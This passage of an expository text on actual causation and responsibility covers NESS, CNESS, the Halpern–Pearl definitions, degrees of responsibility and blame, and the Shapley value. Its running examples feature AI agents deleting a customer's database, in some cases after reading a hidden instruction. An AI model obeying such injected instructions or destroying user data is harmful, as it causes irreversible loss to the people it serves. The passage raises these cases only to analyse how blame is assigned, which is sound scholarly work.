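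This does not rebut premise 4, because the equations are causal from the start, but it makes the circularity less damaging. The equations express only what interventions would do, as Halpern points out, and an investigator can use the test to get from that general knowledge to a verdict on the particular case. Anyone who hopes to explain causation without causal notions still has reason to be dissatisfied. For an investigator, the greater danger is a model that leaves something out. Without *F* and *G*, for example, the NESS test wrongly counts the late command as a cause.

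### Outcomes that depend on chance

Another objection from Fumerton and Kress applies directly to agents that choose at random. Someone plants a bomb triggered by the decay of a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years, and it happens to go off after five minutes. If the decay was truly random, no set of earlier conditions was sufficient for the explosion, so planting the bomb was not a NESS cause, although it was plainly a but-for cause. If a second, reliable bomb was set to explode ten minutes later, planting the first one fails both tests.

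Suppose an agent reads a hidden instruction to delete the database and does so, though such instructions have this effect on only one run in fifty (an invented figure). Reading the instruction was not sufficient for the deletion. A structural model can treat the random draw as an outside factor and hold it at its actual value, and given that draw, the instruction may have been sufficient. But this assumes there is a fact about how the same draw would have turned out without the instruction, which a transcript of the run does not record.

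### Adding a counterfactual

Chains of direct causes create a separate problem for the NESS test. Suppose the first agent holds back (*A* = 0) and the second agent's command deletes the data. Because the first agent held back, the volume is still full when the second command arrives, so that command can empty it. Each step is a direct cause of the next, so plain NESS counts the first agent's restraint as a cause of the loss, even though the customer would also have lost the data if that agent had acted.

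Beckers calls the corresponding verdict about two rock-throwers "unacceptable" and proposes the *Counterfactual NESS* definition, or CNESS, to avoid it. It keeps the NESS test and adds a requirement that the cause made a difference to *how* the outcome came about. For each chain of direct causes, one lists the variables between the candidate and the outcome, which Beckers calls a path. The candidate is a cause if two conditions hold:

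1. It is a NESS cause of the outcome along some path.
2. Some alternative to the candidate would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome along that path, or along any path made up only of variables from it.

When the first agent holds back, the actual path to the loss runs through *F* and *G*. If the agent had issued its command, the command would have caused the loss through *F* alone. Every variable on that path is also on the actual path, so holding back fails the second condition and is not a cause of the loss.

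Under the definition, the first agent's command is still a cause when the second command arrives late. The actual path to the loss then runs through *F*. Without the first command, the path would have run through both *F* and *G*, and *G* is not on the actual path. An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens got this case wrong because it required that the alternative not be a NESS cause of the loss along any path.

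CNESS also covers the case of the guard program that blocks a deletion command. Plain NESS, like Lewis's chains, counts the command as a cause of the data's survival. But issuing no command would also have been sufficient for the data to survive, with no intermediate steps. This empty path counts as part of every path, so CNESS does not count the command as a cause.

These verdicts can change with which intermediate steps the modeller includes. Take the standby agent that deletes the database only if the first agent does not, with *B* = 1 − *A* and *L* = max(*A*, *B*). If the first agent holds back, CNESS rightly does not count its restraint as a cause of the loss. Now add a variable *R* for the first agent's request on its way to the service, so that *R* = *A* and *L* = max(*R*, *B*). The actual path runs through *B*, and the alternative path would have run through *R*, which is not on the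 actual path. CNESS now counts the restraint as a cause, although the new variable only describes a step that was already there. CNESS is in many ways a simplification of the definition that Beckers (2021) defends in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*.

### Very small contributions

Both definitions give a yes-or-no answer, which is awkward when contributions differ greatly in size. In an example of Wright's that Halpern discusses, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause an injury. Only the larger discharge is enough on its own. Wright still counts the smaller one as a cause, by describing the larger one as "at least 1 unit". Under that description, the larger discharge is sufficient for the injury only when combined with the other 13 units.

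By the same method, a defendant who discharged a single unit counts as a cause if we describe the other discharge as "at least 13". Similarly, if a server fails at 1,000 requests a second, and one agent sends 1,000 while another sends one, both agents are causes of the failure.

Wright argues for this result on the grounds that the server fails because of the total number of requests, and who sent which request makes no physical difference. Puppe, Wright's co-author on their 2016 paper, disagrees. She applies the test to each contribution as it actually was, so a contribution too small to make the server fail alone is not a cause if another was large enough to do so. Wright counts trivial contributions as causes but would limit liability for them.

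In a structural model, the answer depends on how the variables are defined. If the larger discharge is a single variable with the value 15, that value is sufficient alone and the smaller discharge is not a cause. If each unit has its own variable, any 14 of them are sufficient and every unit is a cause. Halpern suggests choosing the variables according to what the defendant could have done. The model should use a variable with two values if the defendant could only switch the flow on or off, and a finer scale if the defendant could adjust it.

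Often nobody knows the amounts. In *Corey v. Havener*, a Massachusetts case from 1902, two motorcycles startled a horse, and the court required proof only that each had "contributed" to the injury. For such cases, Wright would simplify the NESS test to count as a cause anything that formed part of a completed causal law, even if the law's conditions were met more than once over. Wright and Puppe report that, for a decision, it would then be enough to show that the decision-maker considered a piece of information and counted it in favour. If an agent read a hidden instruction along with several legitimate ones, an investigator would not have to work out how much weight the agent gave each, but would still have to show that it gave the hidden instruction some weight.

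## The Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause

Under the but-for test, the first agent's deletion command was not a cause, because without it the second agent's command would have emptied the volume four seconds later. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl apply the same test while holding other facts about the night fixed, such as the fact that the second command deleted nothing. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), theirs remains the most influential account of actual causation.

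The definition has three versions. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) calls them the original (2001), the updated (2005) and the modified. That paper introduced the modified version, which is the simplest of the three.

### The three conditions

In the modified version, a set of one or more events is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome actually happened.
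2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at their actual values and change the candidate events, the outcome does not occur.
3. No smaller part of the set of events meets the first two conditions.

The variables we hold fixed are the *witness*, though strictly the witness also includes their values and the alternative we choose for the candidate. In all three versions, if the witness is empty, the second condition is just the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is a cause.

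The third condition excludes unnecessary events from a cause. Without it, as Halpern points out, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing. When a cause consists of several events, each is called *part of a cause*.

### When the second command arrives late

In the model of the late command, *F* and *G* record whether the first and second commands emptied the volume. On the night, *F* was 1 and *G* was 0. To test the first command, we hold *G* at 0 and set *A* to 0:

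*A* = 0 (changed)
*B* = 1
*F* = *A* = 0
*G* = 0 (held, replacing min(*B*, 1 − *F*))
*L* = max(*F*, *G*) = 0

Given that the second command did not delete anything, the customer would have kept the data without the first command, so the first command was a cause of the loss.

To test the second command, we set *B* to 0. The first command still empties the volume, so *F* and *L* are both 1. Holding *A*, *F* or *G* at its actual value makes no difference, because none of them changes when *B* does. The second command was therefore not a cause.

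The late command was not part of a cause either. Setting both *A* and *B* to 0 saves the data, but the pair fails the third condition because the first command meets the second condition on its own. The definition thus improves on applying the but-for test to groups of events, which counted the late command as part of the cause because neither command passed that test alone.

As before, the investigator needs the service's "not found" reply to know that *G* was 0. Audita, an auditing proposal by Du and Chen, applies the definition to agents' logs.

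### When both requests take effect together

If the service carries out both requests at 02:00, the equation for the loss is *L* = max(*A*, *B*). When we set *A* to 0, the only other variable we could usefully hold at its actual value is *B*, which is 1, so *L* = max(0, 1) = 1. The first request alone fails the second condition, and by symmetry so does the second request. If we set both to 0, then *L* = max(0, 0) = 0, so the pair is the cause and each request is part of it.

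The original and updated versions count each request as a cause by itself, because they let us hold *B* at 0 even though its actual value was 1. *L* then equals *A*.

Halpern sees advantages in both answers. Calling each request a cause seems natural, but the modified version distinguishes this case from one in which the service deletes a volume only if it receives both requests, so that *L* = min(*A*, *B*) and each request is a cause alone. Halpern also suggests that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to *parts* of causes in the modified version. An investigator who uses it should therefore report the parts as well. Otherwise, if two companies ran the agents, each could truthfully say that its agent's request was not "a cause". The degree of responsibility adds a measure of how close each request came to being decisive. It equals 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number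 of other changes needed to make the event decisive.

### What the earlier versions allowed

Halpern and Pearl published the updated version in 2005 in *Causes and Explanations*, which explains why one might consider circumstances that did not occur. If fire A destroys a house just before fire B arrives, the loss does not depend on fire A. The loss would have depended on fire A if firefighters had reached the house between the two fires. Similarly, someone might have revoked the second agent's access in the four seconds before its command arrived.

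Without further restrictions, this freedom would also make the late command a cause, because the loss depends on *B* when we hold *A* at 0. The original version therefore requires that the outcome still occur when the candidate has its actual value and the held variables have their chosen values, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. The late command fails this requirement because, with *A* at 0 and *B* at 1, returning *G* to its actual value of 0 saves the data.

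Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that the safeguard misses. A prisoner dies if guard A loads a gun and guard B fires it, or if guard C loads and fires another. In fact, A loads the gun, B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner. Under the original version, A loading the gun is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. By the same reasoning, someone who left an access token on a disk could be a cause of a deletion that another agent carried out with its own token.

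The updated version requires the outcome to occur even when we set only some of the held variables to their chosen values. If C does not shoot and B, as in the actual case, does not shoot either, the prisoner lives, so A's loading of the gun no longer counts as a cause. Hitchcock thinks the original version could also have handled the case with one more variable in the model. The modified version does not need the extra requirement, because it lets us hold variables only at their actual values. C did shoot, so the prisoner dies whether or not A loads the gun.

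The modified version also avoids some odd results that remained after the 2005 update. In an election that one candidate wins 17–2, the losing votes are not causes of the victory. If we add a third candidate who gets no votes, the losing votes become causes under both earlier versions. Halpern explains that if eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, a losing voter could have forced a tie by switching to that candidate too.

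In another of Halpern's examples, two companies release 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified version, only the larger release is a cause. Under the earlier versions, the smaller release is also a cause if the other company could have released, say, 50 kilograms, but not if it could have released only 0 or 100. Wright's version of the NESS test counts the smaller release as a cause either way, and Halpern is unsure which answer is right.

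### The choice of variables

All three versions can reverse their verdict when a modeller adds a harmless-looking variable. Take the guard program that blocks a deletion command, and let *J* be 1 if it does so:

*A* = 1
*J* = *A*
*L* = min(*A*, 1 − *J*)

In this model, the command did not cause the data to survive, because without it *L* would still be 0. Now add *R*, which is 1 if the request is on its way to the service:

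*A* = 1
*R* = *A*
*J* = *A*
*L* = min(*R*, 1 − *J*)

If we hold *R* at 1 and set *A* to 0, the guard sees no command and blocks nothing, but a request still reaches the service, so *L* = 1. Under the definition, the deletion command is now a cause of the data's survival. Hitchcock gives the same example with a rock that appears in mid-air although nobody threw it. Halpern and Pearl replied by letting the modeller declare some combinations of values impossible, such as a request in transit that no agent sent.

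That reply does not help when every combination is possible. Take the two requests that the service carries out together, and let *Q* be 1 if the service deletes the volume on the second request alone:

*Q* = min(*B*, 1 − *A*)
*L* = max(*A*, *Q*)

These equations are true, and they give the same loss as *L* = max(*A*, *B*) for every combination of requests. But if we hold *Q* at its actual value of 0 and set *A* to 0, the customer keeps the data. The first request is therefore a cause by itself, and the second is not part of any cause. The second agent's operator could use this model to argue that its agent did not cause the loss, even though the model contains no false statement.

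Halpern defends the result for the corresponding model of a forest fire, arguing that someone who includes only this variable is asking only whether the fire was due to the lightning, and gets an answer to that question. With variables for all three possibilities (the first request alone, the second alone, or both), the model treats the two requests equally and each becomes a cause, even under the modified version. Halpern describes the definition fairly, but an investigator whose clients have opposing interests needs a reason to prefer the symmetrical model, and the definition does not supply one.

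Halpern and Pearl call dependence on the model "a feature of our model, not a bug". Halpern's *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) is more cautious, describing the choice of variables as a powerful tool that can be abused. The same story can be modeled with different variables. For example, the late command can be represented with *F* and *G*, or with a series of variables for whether the data exist at each second. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) offers some preliminary principles for choosing variables, but concludes that far more work is needed before anyone uses causal models in applications.

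Investigators may also be unsure which model is true, for example because the log does not record whether the requests arrived together. *From Type to Token* (2026) describes a 2025 extension by Wang and colleagues that handles this uncertainty by adding a logic of knowledge and possible worlds. With it, one can ask what an agent knows about whether one event caused another.

### Same equations, different judgments

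People can accept the same model and still disagree about causes. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, describe a homeowner who is away during hot, dry weather. The neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been different or if the neighbour had watered them, so a purely counterfactual definition seems to provide no way to distinguish the two factors. Yet some philosophers count only the weather as a cause, and others disagree.

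Halpern and Hitchcock add to the definition an ordering of possible worlds by how normal they are. As *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) summarises it, normality covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. A witness, meaning the hypothetical changes used to show that the effect depends on the cause, counts only if it does not lead to a world less normal than the actual one. Causes are ranked by their most normal witness.

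This could distinguish the three people who failed to halt the agent, which neither the but-for test nor the NESS test could do. Halting the agent was the supervisor's job, so a world in which the supervisor halts it is more normal than the actual one. The off-duty engineer's inaction is not a cause, because a world in which the engineer wakes up and halts the agent is less normal than the actual one.

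Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, accept that appealing to what is normal introduces a subjective element, but hold that the equations remain "the objective core of causation". Two investigators can then agree on the equations and argue openly about what was normal. However, a finding of causation may already include a judgment about duty. In that case, a court that then asks whether the supervisor breached a duty would be counting the same consideration twice.

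Normality also helps with a case that all three versions get wrong. In Halpern's example, taken from Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there. Similarly, suppose a test agent issues a deletion command only when the guard program is on. If we hold the command fixed and switch the guard off, the data disappear, so switching the guard on counts as a cause of their survival, even though the agent would not have issued the command without the guard. Halpern uses normality to exclude the witness in which there is poison but no antidote, because that world contradicts the story.

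But the late-command case relies on a similar witness. To show that the first command caused the loss, we imagined that the second reached a full volume and deleted nothing, which contradicts the equation for *G*. Under the modified version, a witness can improve on the but-for test only if holding the variables fixed overrides at least one equation, because otherwise they would have taken those values anyway. So the normality rule cannot exclude every witness that breaks an equation, and someone has to decide which ones to allow.

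Rosenberg and Glymour press this point in their review of *Actual Causality*, Halpern's 2016 book, using an example in which two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. If we call it abnormal for the accurate Billy to throw and miss, Suzy's throw alone no longer counts as a cause and the two throws together do, which is wrong. Halpern replies in the book that a world where Billy throws and misses does not seem so abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour think he says this because his theory depends on it. The firefighters do offer some independent support, since something could easily have stopped the second fire in time. But something could also switch off the guard after the test agent has issued its command, so this does not explain why one witness is acceptable and the other isn't.

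The rule also fails to count routine good work as a cause. If a gardener waters the plants as usual, a world without watering is less normal than the actual one, so under the rule the watering did not cause the plants to survive. Likewise, a guard program that always blocks unauthorised deletions would never count as a cause of the data's survival.

### Is the definition fitted to its examples?

Rosenberg and Glymour complain that Halpern offers several accounts of normality, each designed to handle a counterexample to the one before. They count at least four basic rules. One requires the witness to be at least as normal as the actual circumstances, and another requires that no witness for any rival cause be more normal. Under the second rule, whether a candidate counts as a cause depends on which other candidates are in the model.

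They also give a new counterexample to the modified version. A gang leader orders an obedient gang to join in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. Any one shot would have been enough. For a pair of agents, suppose that one sends a deletion request and tells a subordinate agent to do the same, and the service carries out both together:

*A* = 1
*B* = *A*
*L* = max(*A*, *B*)

Setting *A* to 0 saves the data, so the leading agent's request is a but-for cause. Setting *B* to 0 does not save the data, because *A* is still 1. The pair *A* and *B* fails the third condition because *A* alone is enough. The subordinate's request is therefore not even part of a cause, although it would have been if the subordinate had acted independently. If the subordinate obeys only with some probability, the probability that its request caused the loss is still zero, because its request is not a cause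 when it obeys and there is no request when it doesn't.

Rosenberg and Glymour call the verdict on the gang "morally intolerable" because it clears everyone who followed orders. They grant that the same verdict is right for a machine, where it identifies the root fault that an engineer should repair, and they report that Halpern endorses it. It is also useful to the developer of the two agents, since it shows that correcting the leading agent would have been enough, but it seems a poor result for a court. Halpern's technique of adding variables for how the outcome came about can change the verdict. If the model records whether the service acted on one request or on both, the subordinate's request becomes a cause. However, the modeller has to know in advance that the case needs the extra variables.

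Halpern does not claim to have found the right definition, and knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is right. He thinks one can show at most that a definition is useful. Hitchcock doubts that any existing definition matches all our judgments, and suggests that actual causation may be like justice, which has several aspects and is partly subjective. Causal models would still be useful in that case, because they can predict the effects of interventions without any definition of actual causation. *Counterfactual Spaces* reports that some authors now argue for several definitions instead of looking for a single one.

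### The cost of finding a witness

An investigator who accepts the definition and the model may still be unable to compute the answer. With 40 other variables, there are about a trillion possible sets to hold fixed. Computer scientists classify problems by how their worst-case difficulty grows with their size. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but may need a very long search to find one. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

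Under the modified version, deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. Given the witness and the alternative, one can confirm that the event is a cause by solving the equations once. If the candidate is a set of events, one must also show that no smaller part of it would suffice, which puts the problem in a harder class called D₁ᴾ. The earlier versions are harder still because their safeguard requires checking many combinations even after a witness is proposed. These results come from Halpern and from *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014), which also reports earlier work on the original version.

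| Version | Candidate is a single event | Candidate may be a set of events |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Σ₂ᴾ-complete; NP-complete if every variable has only two values | The same, because causes are always single events |
| Updated (2005) | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified (2015) | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

Σ₂ᴾ is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, and D₂ᴾ is the corresponding step up from D₁ᴾ. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) showed that causes are not always single events under the updated version, although Halpern and Pearl had thought they would be, as they are under the original.

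These are worst-case results, and a person can work through the database models by hand. But *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) reports that the difficulty affects even relatively small models, and proposes approximate algorithms for finding causes.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) changes the question to make it easier to compute. In its example, a bank checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her anyway. A better score would not have helped her either, because the bank would not have looked at it. So neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her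 gender was the cause.

The Halpern–Pearl definition requires at least one witness that shows such a dependence. Urbaniak and colleagues instead define a score, called probabilistic causal impact, as a weighted average over many witnesses, and they estimate it by random sampling. The score agreed with the actual-causation verdict in all ten of their checks on a synthetic model, including cases of overdetermination and preemption. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense.

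The weights let the score reflect how ordinary the circumstances were, much as a normality ordering would. Suppose a dropped match starts a fire at a petrol station only because it lights the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the pumps. An analyst can give such an unlikely witness little weight. But the analyst has to choose the weights, and the method needs a causal model that can be used to sample counterfactual outcomes. If only a rare witness reveals the cause, sampling may miss it, and in the worst case finding it takes as much computation as an exhaustive search.

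### Models with chance and simultaneous actions

The standard definition assumes that a variable's causes fix its value exactly, which suits a storage service better than a language model. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) drops this assumption and lets an equation allow several values, so an agent that reads a hidden instruction may or may not issue a deletion command. This removes the need to assume there is a fact about what the same random draw would have produced without the instruction.

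*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) uses these models to give a rival definition. The definition also responds to the complaint about fitting definitions to examples, because it starts from the purpose of causal claims, which Beckers takes to be communicating and learning a causal model. Since an investigator's model may be wrong, Beckers also considers simpler models that remain consistent with the data. An event is a cause if the outcome depends on it in one of these simpler models.

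For the late command, one simplification removes the link from *G* to *L*. The customer then loses the data if the first command empties the volume, and may or may not lose them if it does not. The data might therefore have survived without the first command, so that command was a cause. Ignoring the backup has the same effect as holding *G* at 0, but Beckers gives a reason for ignoring it.

"Might" is a weak requirement. Suppose the agent sometimes deletes databases even without a hidden instruction. If the causal model links the instruction to the command, then the agent might not have issued the command without the instruction, so the instruction counts as a cause, however little it changed the odds. Measuring how much it mattered requires probabilities, and Beckers considers the probabilistic extension of these models far from finished.

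Other researchers use the *situation calculus* instead of structural equations. It is a logical language that represents a history as a sequence of actions. In its basic account of causation, the direct cause is the action that made the outcome true, provided the outcome then stayed true. Earlier actions are also causes if they made that action possible or effective. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) argues that this language can express aspects of changing situations that are hard to capture in structural equations, and describes an extension to actions with uncertain results.

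Until recently, this approach allowed only one action at a time. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, AAAI 2026) extends it to agents that move simultaneously, each without knowing what the others have chosen. In the paper's example, Suzy needs two throws to break a bottle and Billy needs one. Suzy throws once while Billy picks up his stone, both do something else for a turn, and then both throw and the bottle breaks. What they do in that middle turn is not a cause. Suzy's first throw is in the causal chain because it allowed her second to break the bottle.

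For the final turn, Karimian and colleagues look for the smallest sets of moves that were sufficient for the outcome. Suzy's throw is one such set and Billy's is another. This approach is closer to the NESS test than to Halpern and Pearl's definition, and under it each of the two simultaneous deletion requests would be sufficient alone. Doing nothing is never an actual cause in this account, so the supervisor's failure to halt the agent cannot be one. They treat such failures separately as a matter of strategic responsibility, which depends on what an agent could have chosen to do.

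*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) extends the situation calculus to outcomes that build up gradually. Its example is a reactor core that heats up by 35 degrees a second after a pipe ruptures, by 55 if the cooling system fails, and by 100 if both happen. The action that caused the overheating may come well before the temperature crosses the danger threshold. The paper proves that its definition is equivalent to a modified but-for test, in which one removes the cause together with any actions it preempted and checks whether the outcome still follows. In the database case, one would remove the late command along with the first, and the data would survive. Applying the test still requires identifying which actions the cause preempted.

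## Degrees of responsibility, and blame

The Halpern–Pearl definition counts each of two simultaneous deletion requests as a cause of the loss, or at least as part of one. It does the same for each of a hundred requests, although one among a hundred seems to matter less. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) captures this difference with a *degree of responsibility*, which is 0 for an event that is not a cause and 1/(*k* + 1) for a cause. Here *k* is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change for the outcome to depend on the event.

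In the election won 11–0, five of the winner's supporters would have to switch before any one of the remaining six could reverse the result. So *k* is 5, and each voter has degree 1/6. In the election won 6–5, *k* is 0 and each of the six winning votes has degree 1.

If the storage service carries out two deletion requests together, removing either one makes the other decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If a single agent issues the command and the supervisor fails to halt it, the loss depends on both, so each has degree 1. If a halt needs two supervisors' approval and neither gives it, the command has degree 1 and each supervisor's omission has degree 1/2, because one approval would have halted the command only if the other supervisor had also approved.

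### What the number counts

Chockler and Halpern count only the variables that we change, and the degrees given here follow their rule. The rule affects the result in the example of the command that arrives four seconds late. The witness for the first command holds *G* at its actual value of 0, which doesn't count as a change, so the first command has degree 1. A later version, which Halpern uses with the modified definition, also counts variables held at their actual values, and gives the first command degree 1/2.

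Even under the original count, the degree of responsibility depends on which cases we are willing to consider. Chockler and Halpern point out that someone may refuse to consider a case in which an accurate thrower misses. Similarly, if we refuse to consider a case in which a deletion command reaches a full volume and deletes nothing, we have to suppose that the second agent sent no command. This counts as one change, so the first command's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2.

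Designers can use the measure before anything goes wrong. Suppose a provider keeps three copies of a database, any one of which is enough to preserve the data. Each copy has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the data's survival. Chockler and Halpern note that no component of a fault-tolerant system should have a high degree of responsibility for the outcome.

Halpern calls this "admittedly a naive definition", and it handles unequal contributions poorly. Suppose one agent sends 1,000 requests a second to the server that fails at that rate, and another agent sends one. The single request would be decisive if the first agent sent 999 instead, which is only one change, so the single request has degree 1/2.

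Halpern discusses the same problem using blocks of votes, and considers either weighting the variables or counting how many of the possible changes would make the event decisive. Counting would give the single request degree 1/1,000, because only one of the thousand other loads the first agent could have sent makes the request decisive. Halpern also cites experiments suggesting that people's judgments depend on both how many changes are needed and how many ways there are to make them.

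### Blame as expected responsibility

The degree of responsibility assumes we know what happened and how the system works. Someone choosing an action usually knows less. Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect its action to have. For each situation the agent considers possible, we multiply the situation's probability by the action's degree of responsibility in that situation, then add the results.

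"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives an example in which ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each has degree of blame 1/10, because each had a one-in-ten chance of firing the fatal shot. If the marksman with the live bullet had been wrongly certain that he was firing a blank, his responsibility would be 1 and his blame 0.

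Suppose an agent about to delete a database considers three situations equally likely. The command may affect only a test copy, in which case the agent's degree of responsibility is 0. A second agent may be sending the same command, in which case the first agent's degree would be 1/2. Or the first agent may be the only one acting, in which case its degree would be 1. Its degree of blame is the average of these, (0 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 1/2.

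The degree of blame depends on which beliefs we use. Halpern distinguishes what the agent believed before acting, what it should have believed, and what it believes afterwards, and reports that different legal theories have treated each as relevant. If the agent learns all the facts afterwards, its degree of blame under those later beliefs equals its degree of responsibility. For a language-model agent, even the beliefs it held before acting are hard to establish, because a transcript records what the agent read and wrote, not the probabilities it assigned. An investigator may find it easier to ask what a careful reader of the same files would have believed.

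### Dividing one loss into shares

Degrees of responsibility don't determine how two companies should divide the cost of a loss, because the degrees need not add up to 1. The six decisive voters each have a degree of 1, for a total of 6. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the benefits of cooperation, does produce shares that add up to the whole.

To apply it to the database, let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the customer would lose the data when the parties in group *S* act as they actually did and everyone else does what would protect the data. Otherwise *v*(*S*) is 0. Add the parties to an empty group one at a time, and record how much *v* rises when each one joins. A party's Shapley value is its average rise over every possible order of joining. With *n* parties, the share of party *i* is the sum, over all groups *S* that do not contain *i*, of

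|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

When either of two requests is enough to cause the loss, the first to join raises *v* from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. When the loss requires both a command and a failure to halt it, the second to join raises *v* from 0 to 1, and each again gets 1/2.

| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
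|---|---|---|
| Two simultaneous requests, either sufficient | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| One command and one supervisor's failure to halt it | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| One command and two supervisors, both needed for a halt, neither acting | Command 1, each supervisor 1/2 | Command 2/3, each supervisor 1/6 |
| One command and three people, any of whom could have halted it | 1 each | 1/4 each |
| Two commands, the second arriving late | First 1, second 0 | 1/2 each |

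The degree of responsibility measures how close an event came to being decisive. An engineer can use it to find a single change that would have prevented the loss. The Shapley value measures what share of the loss to assign to each party, which is more useful to an insurer dividing a bill. It does not show whether either party could have prevented the loss alone, since it assigns the same shares in the first two cases.

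The last case shows a more serious limitation. The late command deleted nothing, but it gets half the loss because it would have deleted the data if the first agent had not acted. The function *v* records only whether the data are lost, not how. An insurer should therefore establish which commands were causes before dividing the loss among them.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, defend the Shapley value with a theorem proved by Young in 1985. It is the only method that meets three conditions:

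1. The shares add up to the total.
2. Renaming the parties does not change their shares.
3. If a party contributes at least as much to every group in one scenario as in another, its share is at least as large.

The first condition is the most open to dispute. Friedenberg and Halpern mention an argument by the philosopher David Cooper, who compares some collective wrongs to a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient contributes a specific amount of it. The same formula can also divide a reward among several agents during training.

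### Blameworthiness and intention

Neither measure considers what someone would have had to give up to act differently. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) imagine that Bob could have saved Tom only by sacrificing his own life. Bob did nothing and Tom died. Bob's choice determined whether Tom lived, but people do not usually blame him.

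Their *degree of blameworthiness* compares the action taken, *a*, with each alternative, *a*′. It starts with how much more likely the agent believed *a* was to produce the outcome, and reduces that difference according to the extra cost of *a*′:

[P(outcome if *a*) − P(outcome if *a*′)] × (*N* − extra cost of *a*′)/*N*

A negative difference in probability or a negative extra cost counts as 0. The number *N* must be larger than the cost of any available action, and it determines how far cost can excuse the agent. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest result for any alternative.

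Suppose an agent believes that an immediate deletion has a 30 per cent chance of losing a customer's data, and that asking for confirmation first would reduce the chance to 5 per cent. If asking has an extra cost of 10 and *N* is 100, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. If asking has an extra cost of 90, the agent's blameworthiness falls to 0.025.

An agent's blameworthiness can differ from its degree of blame. If an agent is certain that another agent will send the same deletion request, its own request does not change the probability of loss, so its blameworthiness is 0. Its degree of blame is still 1/2, because it expects to be one of two sufficient causes.

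Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention as a separate component of moral responsibility. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action had no effect on whether that outcome occurred. In the standard trolley problem, someone pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley away from five people onto a side track, where it kills one man. The person would have pulled the lever even if doing so had no effect on the man, so his death was not intended. In a variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and only hitting the man stops the trolley. The person would then have no reason to pull the lever unless the trolley hit him, so hitting him is intended.

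An agent that deletes a volume to free up space does not intend the customer's loss if it would have issued the command even without that loss. But this definition of intent assumes that the agent acts to maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A language model does not come with a list of what it values, so an investigator would have to infer its values from its behaviour.

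### When everyone expects the others to do it

Individual blameworthiness can nearly disappear in a group. In an example from Friedenberg and Halpern, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, and so overfishes too. The fish die out, but each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0, because each correctly believed that holding back would make almost no difference.

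Friedenberg and Halpern first assess the blameworthiness of the group as a whole, based on how much the fishermen could have reduced the risk by coordinating and what coordinating would have required of them. The group has little blameworthiness if no two fishermen spoke the same language, and a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members.

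In their example, a seven-member committee needs four votes to pass a bill, and five members vote no. One of the five believed that each of the other six had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also believed that a coalition of *n* members could raise each member's chance by 5*n* percentage points at a cost of 100*n*, and that changing her own vote would cost another 2,000. Given these beliefs, the committee's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and hers is about 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, the committee's figure would be the same, but hers would rise to about 0.120.

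This makes the operators' arrangements relevant in the case of the two deletion agents. If the agents could have checked a shared list of planned deletions at little cost, the pair may be blameworthy even though each was certain that the other would act. Judging this requires an estimate of the cost of every feasible way of coordinating, which Friedenberg and Halpern accept may be very difficult to model in detail.

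### Beckers's conditions for AI systems

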